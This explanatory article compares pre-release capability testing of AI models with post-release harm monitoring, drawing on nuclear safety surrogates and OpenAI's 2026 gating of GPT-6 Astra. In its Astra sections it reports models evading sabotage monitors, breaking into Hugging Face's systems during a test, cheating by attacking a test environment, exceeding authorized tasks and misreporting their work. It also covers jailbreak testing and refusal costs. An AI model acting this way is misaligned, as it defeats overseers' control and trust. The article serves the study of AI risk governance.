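# Capability testing before release versus harm monitoring after release for AI

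## Where risk can be measured between a model's abilities and the harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant. People who want to measure the risks of these models disagree about when to do it. Some test what a model can do before its developer releases it, and want the results to determine whether and how it is released. Others doubt that these tests reveal much about any harm the model eventually causes. They would rather collect data on what happens once people use the model, and strengthen society's defenses.

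### The risk chain

A model's ability leads to harm only if someone gets access to the model and uses it, something goes wrong, and somebody suffers a loss, from which they recover well or badly. The risk chain is the sequence of ability, access, use, incident, harm, and recovery. Upstream means closer to the model's abilities, and downstream means closer to the harm. Neither side disputes that the chain exists. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025), the best-known statement of the case for monitoring harms, starts from "a long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact". A company that tests for dangerous abilities also assumes a chain, since an ability is dangerous only because of what could follow from it.

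| Stage | Measurable quantity | Who can measure it | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Success rate on test tasks | The developer, and outside testers to whom it gives access | During training |
| Access | Number and kind of users; strength of the safeguards they face | The developer, or whoever hosts the model | First internal use |
| Use | Requests, attempts at misuse, blocked accounts | The host of the model | Hours or days after use begins |
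| Incident | Attacks, failures, near misses | Victims, security firms, police, regulators | Days to months after the event |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries, money lost | Hospitals, insurers, courts, statistical offices | Months to years after the event |
| Recovery | Time to restore a service; share of the loss made good | The affected organizations, insurers, governments | After the harm, sometimes by years |

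Measurements taken closer to the harm tend to arrive later, and the developer holds less of the data. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machine, so no single host can observe how the model is used, and the next reliable data may be incident reports.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. For example, testers might have the model try to break into simulated computer networks and count how often it succeeds. They often remove the model's safeguards first (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) to learn what a user could get it to do if the safeguards failed. A gate is a rule that makes release depend on the result of an evaluation. It usually sets a threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. The best-known gates are in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish.

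Release, which many writers call "deployment", means making a model available outside the company that built it. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, including in training and testing, whether or not the model is later released. Access and use therefore begin before the release date.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Near misses are useful to count because, where they outnumber disasters, they provide more data for statistical analysis. Harm monitoring is the systematic collection of data on use, misuse, incidents and damage once a model is in use. Much of this data concerns events that come before any harm. For example, a company that counts blocked requests for malicious software is measuring use, and it still has to work out how those requests relate to actual break-ins, just as a tester has to do with test scores.

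Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to limit harm, absorb it and recover. Suppose the same malicious program locks the computers of two hospitals. One restores its records from backups overnight, and the other cancels surgeries for a month. A list of incidents would count each attack once, even though the second did more harm.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Criminals make 200 attempts a year at some kind of computer fraud, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. Expected harm is the product of the three:

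200 attempts × 0.05 × $10 million = 10 successes and $100 million a year.

Now a developer builds a model that doubles the success rate to 10%. If criminals get hold of it and nothing else changes, the yearly figures become 20 successes and $200 million.

Testers can detect the doubling before any criminal has made an attempt. They could run 400 simulated frauds without the model and 400 with it, and would expect about 20 successes without it and 40 with it. Each batch contains as many attempts as criminals make in two years, but a laboratory can run them as fast as its budget allows.

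Incident counts take longer. In the first three months after release, five of 50 attempts succeed on average, up from 2.5 before. But under the old rate, about one quarter in ten would have five or more successes, so an observer could easily attribute them to chance. After six months the typical count is ten, compared with five under the old rate, and chance alone would produce a count that high only about 3% of the time. By then the extra successes have cost $50 million. These figures assume that victims notice and report every fraud immediately, which does not happen in practice.

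But the test has measured only one of the three factors. If the model also makes fraud so cheap that attempts triple to 600, there are 60 successes and $600 million of damage, while the test still shows only a doubling. If banks instead use the same model to catch stolen money sooner, and damage per success falls to $5 million, 20 successes cost $100 million, the same as ten did before. A prediction of more harm based on the test would then have been wrong. A count of incidents reflects the tripled attempts but not the banks' improvement. Only the total money lost reflects all three factors, and that figure is the last to become available.

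### Why engineers measure something earlier than the harm

Incident counts are more informative in the fraud example, with its ten successes a year, than they are for rare disasters. If a model raises the rate of a disaster from an expected once in 50 years to once in 25, the chance of a decade without one falls from about 82% to about 67%. Such a decade is likely at either rate, so an observer learns very little from it.

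Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty, and they partly address it with surrogate metrics. These measure something earlier in the risk chain because the final harm, death from radiation, is too rare or too late to count. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two health objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the prompt-death risk that Americans generally face from other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

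These are very small numbers. Hossein Nourbakhsh writes in the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, that an industry method for newer reactor designs translates them into 5 in 10 million per plant-year for early death within a mile of the site and 2 in a million for fatal cancer within ten miles. If 1,000 people lived within that mile, a plant exactly at the first limit would cause one early death every 2,000 years on average, so nobody can check compliance by counting deaths.

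So the agency uses the frequencies of two events that come before the deaths. The NRC's *Core damage frequency* glossary entry defines core damage frequency as the likelihood that, given the reactor's design and operation, "an accident could cause the fuel in the reactor to be damaged". The narrower technical definition covers accidents in which water no longer covers the core and the core heats up until severe fuel damage is likely, in enough of the core to affect public health if the radioactive material escaped. The NRC uses this frequency as the surrogate for the risk of fatal cancer, and large early release frequency as the surrogate for the risk of prompt death. A large early release is a rapid, unmitigated escape of radioactive material from the containment building before evacuation and other emergency measures take effect.

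The guideline values are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early releases. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) explains how staff apply them when an owner asks to change a plant's licensed design or operation. Staff would not normally consider a change that raises core damage frequency by more than 1 in 100,000. They consider a rise of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 only if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000. For large early releases, every figure is ten times lower. These limits work much like a gate, but they are deliberately flexible. The NRC treats them as indicative and weighs them together with safety margins, backup systems and other engineering evidence.

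Both frequencies come from probabilistic risk assessment rather than from counts of damaged cores. The assessment models the ways a plant's equipment and operators can fail and how likely each failure is. At the guideline value, a fleet of 100 reactors would suffer one core-damage accident a century, so the surrogate is itself too rare to count well. The NRC cites the scarcity of data on rare events as a reason its decisions are so uncertain, and it models risk partly to cope with that. It says it uses surrogates on top of the models because they are easier to compute than the full risk to health, which also depends on matters outside the reactor, such as how many people live nearby.

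### What a surrogate needs

A surrogate is useful only if its link to the harm is known. For reactors, engineers can calculate much of that link, because they can model how radioactive material leaves damaged fuel, gets past the containment building and reaches people. The NRC staff chose a frequency of 1 in 100,000 for large early releases by estimating from existing risk assessments how low it had to be for a plant to meet the objective on prompt deaths, without being unduly strict.

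An earlier attempt failed because the link between the surrogate and the health objectives was badly estimated. The 1986 policy proposed a different surrogate, a "large release" of radioactive material, with a limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year. In 1990 the commissioners believed this limit was stricter than the health objectives, but within a factor of ten of them. Staff spent years trying to define a large release, and concluded in 1993 that under any definition the limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives. The commission dropped the effort. Its advisory committee had already warned against this kind of drift. Under the NRC guidelines, a subordinate objective should, among other things, be consistent with the goal above it, simplify that goal, and not be so conservative that it creates a new policy in practice. The estimation error made this surrogate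 too strict, but such errors can also make a surrogate too lenient.

Harm can also reach people by a route that the surrogate does not cover. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticized US plant risk assessments for considering only damage to the reactor core, when the used fuel in storage pools was also a serious health hazard. A plant with a very low core damage frequency could therefore still have a dangerous pool. The choice of final harm leaves gaps too. The two health objectives are about deaths, and NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that no goal covered contaminated land, although the Chernobyl accident had shown how large that loss can be. The NRC also conceded in 2018 that the risk models could not explicitly account for how well the organization running a plant performs.

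The same two requirements apply to AI. A score on a capability evaluation is a surrogate for harm if a given rise in the score goes with a roughly known rise in damage, and if most of the damage would depend on the ability that the test measures. The fraud example assumed the first requirement. That link is harder, though not impossible, to establish for a model than for a reactor, because attackers choose whether to act and defenders respond, while reactor fuel does neither. Downstream data partly shares this problem, since counts of blocked requests and near misses are also surrogates.

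### Measuring at a stage and intervening there

Standard risk management separates the question of where to measure risk from the question of where to reduce it, though people often confuse the two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, of which only mitigation reduces risk. In analysis, an organization gathers information about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In evaluation, which here means judging risk rather than testing a model, the organization compares the result with criteria it set beforehand.

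Risk can be measured at one point in the chain and addressed at another. A test before release might show that a model finds flaws in widely used software, and the best response might be far downstream, warning the software's makers so that they can repair it. Conversely, a run of fraud reports from banks might lead a developer to retrain the model. A gate combines an upstream measurement with an upstream intervention, which is probably why people arguing about testing so often treat the two as one. When Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks are realized when AI is deployed, and that efforts should therefore concentrate on that stage, they are mainly making a claim about where to intervene. Someone could accept that claim and still want the tests, so that defenders know what to prepare for.

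Nuclear regulation combines measurements from different stages. The NRC wants a calculation before it approves a change to a plant, and performance monitoring afterward to check that the calculation's assumptions hold. A release counts as early only if it comes before emergency measures take effect, so a town that learns to evacuate faster can lower a nearby reactor's large early release frequency with no change to the reactor itself.

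The stages constrain each other in one respect, because some interventions become unavailable over time. A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it or restrict who uses it when measurements at a later stage show a problem. Once the developer has released the model's weights for download, it can do neither, however good the data on harm later becomes.

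## The case for testing abilities before release

People who want to test models before release worry about harms that cannot be undone, such as a pandemic. A developer also cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Supporters of testing therefore think that, while one company still controls every copy of a model, testers should find out whether it could help someone build a weapon.

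Most industries learned about safety from their accidents. When an aircraft crashed, investigators found the cause and the manufacturer changed the design to make later aircraft safer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doubt that this approach will be enough for frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. Some possible harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with a model's help, could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to apply the lesson. Abilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist, and competition pushes companies to hurry. They add that an advanced model might hide what it can do, although such a model could also fool the testers.

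Counting incidents would not help with engineered pandemics, because the first one may be catastrophic. Before release, only the developer and the testers it invites can examine the model. If they don't test for a dangerous ability, everyone else will learn of it when someone uses it.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who act on a test result are acting before any harm has confirmed the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early on thin evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm, especially if AI abilities improve suddenly.

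Whether to delay a release depends partly on how likely the model is to cause serious damage. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage if its developer releases it now, and two months of work on safeguards would cut that chance to 1%. The delay avoids an expected loss of 0.04 × $100 billion = $4 billion. If it costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile, even though 95 times out of 100 an immediate release would have caused no disaster and the delay would look like a false alarm. But if the initial chance were only 0.1%, the delay would avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million, so the developer should release the model now.

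A capability evaluation can show that a model can do something earlier models could not, but not how likely harm is. People who favor early action think the new ability justifies limited precaution when the possible harm is large enough. Their opponents want some evidence that the chance of harm is closer to 5% than to 0.1%.

Agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify which precaution can soften the dilemma. Holden Karnofsky, who has funded and written about AI safety for many years, called such agreements "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper. If a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must delay release or further development until specified safeguards are in place. This commitment restricts a company little while the ability is far off, so people who disagree about how soon the danger will come can support the same rule.

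### From a research proposal to company policy

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) developed the research case for this kind of testing. In it, Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups proposed that developers evaluate whether a model has abilities that could cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to use them that way. Tests of inclination are usually called alignment evaluations.

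Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it called "a living document". Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that have published such frameworks since governments and companies met in Seoul in 2024 to discuss AI safety.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which covers the framework's 2025 revision, describes two levels of ability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. It must also do this during the development of a Critical model, even if it does not plan to release the model.

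### How a gate works: GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI said for the first time that one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It released the model on September 3. The events between that statement and the release show how a gate works in practice.

Testing before release begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and how. Without one, testers don't know which abilities to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, lists three catastrophic scenarios for cybersecurity. Someone might build an attack program that spreads by itself through widely used software, disrupt the control systems of critical infrastructure, or break into the international financial system and cause losses of many billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort that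 an attacker needs. It also considers attacks that the model might start on its own.

The threshold turns these threats into a level of ability. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

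A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Security engineers call a well-protected target "hardened".

This threshold does not specify a frequency or amount of damage, unlike the limits that nuclear regulators use. That is common in the industry. Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve frameworks on how well they define the amount of risk the company will accept, and every company scored below 25%.

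#### Finding the most a model can do

Testers then try to find the limits of what the model can do. If it refuses to answer a dangerous question, they can't tell whether it knew the answer, so refusals can make a model look less able than it is. For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests for Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, on which expert consensus scores 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI therefore treats Astra as having exceeded the expert level, although its true score could lie anywhere between 63% and 90%.

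For more dangerous biology, OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, meant to answer requests that the released version would refuse. Testers also try different prompts and supporting software. OpenAI still calls its results a lower bound on the model's abilities, because more time or a better setup might reveal abilities that the testers missed.

In cybersecurity, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had partly memorized the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in using a different one it recalled from its training. The company then built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody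 had reported.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code (four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many steps (solved at least once) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

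Irregular, an outside security company, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. OpenAI ran the other two itself.

OpenAI's own security experts supervised the test closest to the wording of the threshold. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of the core of an operating system, and told it to break into each. The model could run up to 64 assistant agents at once. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control within 12 hours.

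#### Comparing the results with the threshold

OpenAI acted before it had all of this evidence. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that results from the previous few days meant it could not rule out the Critical level. That was enough to trigger precautions. OpenAI confirmed the designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

The published results leave some doubt about whether Astra met the definition. The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts describe success against two. Irregular found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The two groups may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". Outsiders can't check because OpenAI has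 withheld the product names to protect software that its makers may not have fixed yet. If OpenAI applied its threshold too readily, it erred on the side of caution, as a precautionary rule is designed to do.

#### Safeguards and the decision

OpenAI could still release the model after it reached the threshold, but it needed stronger safeguards, first for its own work on the model and then for the public version. In August the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, encrypted the model's weights and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July.

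A second round of tests measured the safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks that would defeat the full set of protections without making the model much less capable, and found none. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that helped with writing attacks, and says it added protections against them.

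OpenAI also adjusted who could use which abilities. In tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a known flaw. The version for vetted security professionals completed 92%, because defenders often need such a demonstration to judge how serious a flaw is.

The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

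Finally, somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides after receiving a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of internal safety leaders. The leadership approved Astra for release even though tests had shown that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. For example, when testers instructed it to hide sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors. The company judged that better behavior and additional layers of protection made up for this, but an outsider cannot tell from the phrase "sufficiently minimized" how to check that judgment.

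The whole process took 27 days from the first public warning. Without the tests, the first sign of Astra's abilities might have been a real attack. OpenAI reported the flaws that Astra found to the software's makers, and in the expert-led tests it did so promptly after the work ended. Early testing can therefore help defenders even when it does not stop a release.

A model can be above the threshold in one field and below it in another. OpenAI placed Astra at High, not Critical, for biological and chemical weapons. Astra did not reach the Critical mark on any of four tests of advanced biological design, although OpenAI says the marks were difficult to set for the three new tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and similarly concluded in its system card that the model had reached CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not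 CB-2, its threshold for new ones.

### When the problem is the model's behavior

Later the same month, OpenAI held back a model for a different reason. On September 28, it said it had shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and reporting its work to users.

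These were alignment evaluations, so Jain was describing how this model tended to behave, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do. A tendency to exceed instructions is more dangerous in a model that can break into well-protected systems. Training that improves a model's abilities can also make its behavior worse. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI was trying to make the model give up less easily on difficult tasks, and had to balance this against the risk that it would carry on without permission.

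This is probably the strongest case so far for supporters of testing before release, because a company gave up a planned launch over its own test results before any customer had used the model. But the decision supports release rules that consider more than ability. A rule based only on ability thresholds could have allowed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra with the same safeguards as its predecessor.

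Results about behavior also depend heavily on the situation that testers create. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and left open a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a different simulation. On September 9, OpenAI cautioned in an addition to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

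OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes a stricter approach, with protections for research, internal use and release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that document, says that the company has introduced safety cases and accepts that they will slow its releases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Under an ability threshold, a company can release a model unless tests reveal a danger, whereas a safety case requires positive evidence of safety before release.

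### Who controls the gate

The companies wrote all of these rules themselves and can loosen them. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised its framework in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped one of the industry's clearest "then" clauses from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

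OpenAI was rewriting its framework again while deciding what to do about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite on August 18, 11 days after OpenAI first warned about the model. OpenAI used the same two conditions on September 1 as it had on August 7, so it did not weaken this threshold to get Astra through. Still, OpenAI had the power to change the threshold while also wanting to sell the model.

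A rule can also be too vague to restrict anyone. The ailabwatch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, but said it "isn't much of a commitment". The framework's sections on safeguards generally did not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, found similar problems across the industry. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Several measured risk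 relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standards could give the others a reason to lower theirs.

These scores are for written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also predate the events of 2026. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they think the companies could practically do better. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

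One of the companies' two main replies is that they need flexibility, because nobody yet knows the best way to test or protect these models. This is convincing for the tests themselves. OpenAI retired several older cybersecurity tests because they had become too easy to be informative, and a rule that forced it to keep them would have made its pre-release check worse. But uncertainty about methods doesn't justify a framework that leaves it unclear who can stop a release. Ziosi and colleagues make the related criticism that new safety practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it.

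The other reply, made by Anthropic, is that if one careful company pauses while its rivals carry on, the less careful companies will lead the field and the world may be no safer. That may well be true, but it is a better argument for common rules than for letting each company set its own. OpenAI moved partly in that direction on November 30, when its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for common safety standards.

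OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders check its work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will independently evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises and procedures for handling disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Outside assessors can make it harder for a company to misreport a result or ignore an inconvenient one, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

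California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. If a developer promises only to "consider" a pause, it would be hard to show that it broke that promise.

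## The case for watching harms and building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that even a strict, well-enforced testing requirement before release would do much against misuse. A model's abilities do not determine whether anyone uses it to cause harm, so they think most defenses have to be outside the model. They made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) and extended it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal, although both transformed society over several decades, so by "normal" they do not mean harmless or unimportant.

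### A phishing attack, step by step

A phishing email tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of the email may be harmless in itself. For example, it might tell an employee that a project is due today and ask her to open a web page. The page steals her password, and the attacker never has to show it to the model.

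*AI as Normal Technology* breaks an attack into separate tasks and argues that none is inherently malicious. The table adds an innocent reason for doing each one.

| Step | Innocent reason to ask a model for it | Defense outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Search social media for people who have posted personal details | A recruiter is looking for candidates | Few, because the details are public |
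| Write each person a persuasive message | A company is advertising a product | Email filters; security training for staff |
| Collect passwords on a fake web page | None needed: the attacker's page does this without the model | Browser warnings about malicious sites |
| Use the passwords to enter accounts | An IT department is automating its logins | Operating system features that prevent unauthorized access |

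Only the attacker's own program connects these steps. A request to a model for one persuasive email does not reveal whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. A model might refuse the last step, which looks the most suspicious, but a criminal could do it with an ordinary script.

If models refuse to write persuasive emails because phishers could use them, honest users lose the most. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for such an email is a phisher, and all the requests look alike. A model that refuses some of them at random turns away, on average, 999 honest users for every phisher, and it can stop every phisher only by refusing everyone.

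An email filter can check where a message came from, where its link leads, and whether thousands of other people received something similar. If the message gets through, the browser can still warn the recipient about the linked page. Engineers developed these defenses over decades to stop human criminals, and a filter that blocks a malicious link does so whether a person or a model wrote the email.

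Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harmful requests to a model can look harmless. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They would rather stop the attacker by having suppliers screen orders for materials. Similarly, a propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading framing later. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

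### When a safeguard in the model is worthwhile

Some outputs are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of sexual images of children, and they think it important that developers train models to refuse such requests. They also accept that such training has made chatbots less offensive and makes misuse somewhat harder for casual wrongdoers.

They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model lacks the context to determine whether the subject consented, so the example supports their argument about context. They agreed, but added that refusing to generate any nude images is still worthwhile because it burdens honest users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

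Cullen O'Keefe (2024) objected to their general rule in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose. They largely concede his point in the correction about nude images. If refusing can be worthwhile even without the full context, then whether a model should refuse depends on how much harm the refusal prevents and how much honest use it blocks. Refusing to explain how to make a known virus more contagious blocks some legitimate research, but far less than refusing to discuss biology, and it might prevent something much worse than a stolen password.

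Developers can also get some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who users are, for example by confirming that they belong to a research institution, because such facts are hard to fake. OpenAI did something similar when it gave vetted security professionals a version of GPT-6 Astra that would write demonstration attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against supplying context by giving the model extensive access to a user's personal data, which an attacker might then steal through the model. Identity checks are another way to supply context and avoid most of that danger, but they don't help once anyone can download the model. They would also do little about the phishing email, since a phisher can open the same kind of account as a marketer.

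### Marginal risk

Criminals could already do many of the things that a model helps with. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could do with older models or no AI. In the earlier fraud example, criminals had 10 successes a year without the model and 20 with it, so its marginal risk was 10 successes, or $100 million. But if they could already get 18 successes with an older model, the new one would add only two, or $20 million. Existing defenses also reduce marginal risk, because an attack that banks already block adds none.

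Narayanan and Kapoor worked with a large group of other researchers to develop a framework for such comparisons. They concluded that open models added little to the risk of people finding software flaws automatically, but added substantially to the risk of people making sexual images of others without their consent.

These conclusions date from early 2024, long before Astra broke into a widely used browser. Astra's weights are not public, but an open-weight model with similar abilities would need a new assessment. This is compatible with the original argument, which calls for a separate, evidence-based comparison for each kind of misuse.

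The choice of baseline also makes a large difference. If five models in a row each add two successful frauds a year, every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of only $20 million, even though the five models together have doubled the yearly damage from $100 million to $200 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the relevant information is already online. In their 2024 essay, they described the hard parts as obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. They criticized an OpenAI study for comparing a model with the internet only as a source of information, when an attacker also needs a laboratory and supplies.

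*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a long blog post criticizing their view, calls biology the most concrete catastrophic risk because a model only has to lower the skill an attacker needs. Newer test results give this some support. OpenAI treats Astra as having passed the expert level on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, although the model's refusals leave its true score uncertain. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, but practical know-how was one of the obstacles the 2024 argument relied on.

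### Four ways to govern a new technology

*AI as Normal Technology* builds its policy advice on four approaches to governing emerging technologies that the law scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens described in a 2017 article.

| Approach | Timing | Method | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and set rules to match | Risks are hard to estimate before release |
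| Precaution | Before harm | Restrict a technology that might be dangerous, even without proof | Risks are hard to estimate before release |
| Liability | After harm | Make those responsible pay for the damage | Causes are hard to prove, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful development |
| Resilience | After harm, with preparation beforehand | Limit the damage and recover | Much of the cost falls on people other than the developer |

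The first three difficulties come from the 2025 essay. The last is a concession in the 2024 essay, which gives the example of realistic fake images. Anyone can now make them, so others have to learn new ways to check whether a picture is genuine.

Marchant and Stevens thought that approaches applied before harm occurs suit AI poorly, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. One of their examples is a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had made.

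This case shows how badly a test can mislead. But independent researchers could have found the same failure before hospitals bought the tool, by trying it on other hospitals' records and excluding anything a doctor did after suspecting sepsis. The case therefore supports realistic outside testing as much as it supports monitoring.

Effects on society are harder to test for, because they depend on how millions of people respond. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized by September 2025. They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 forecast what AI would look like in 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he has conceded that those about its social effects mostly were not. This supports their view that nobody can predict AI's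 harms from its abilities alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to calculations like the one that weighed a 5% chance of disaster against a 0.1% chance. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. An AI catastrophe has neither similar past events nor a precise model, so they consider the estimates personal judgments, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter.

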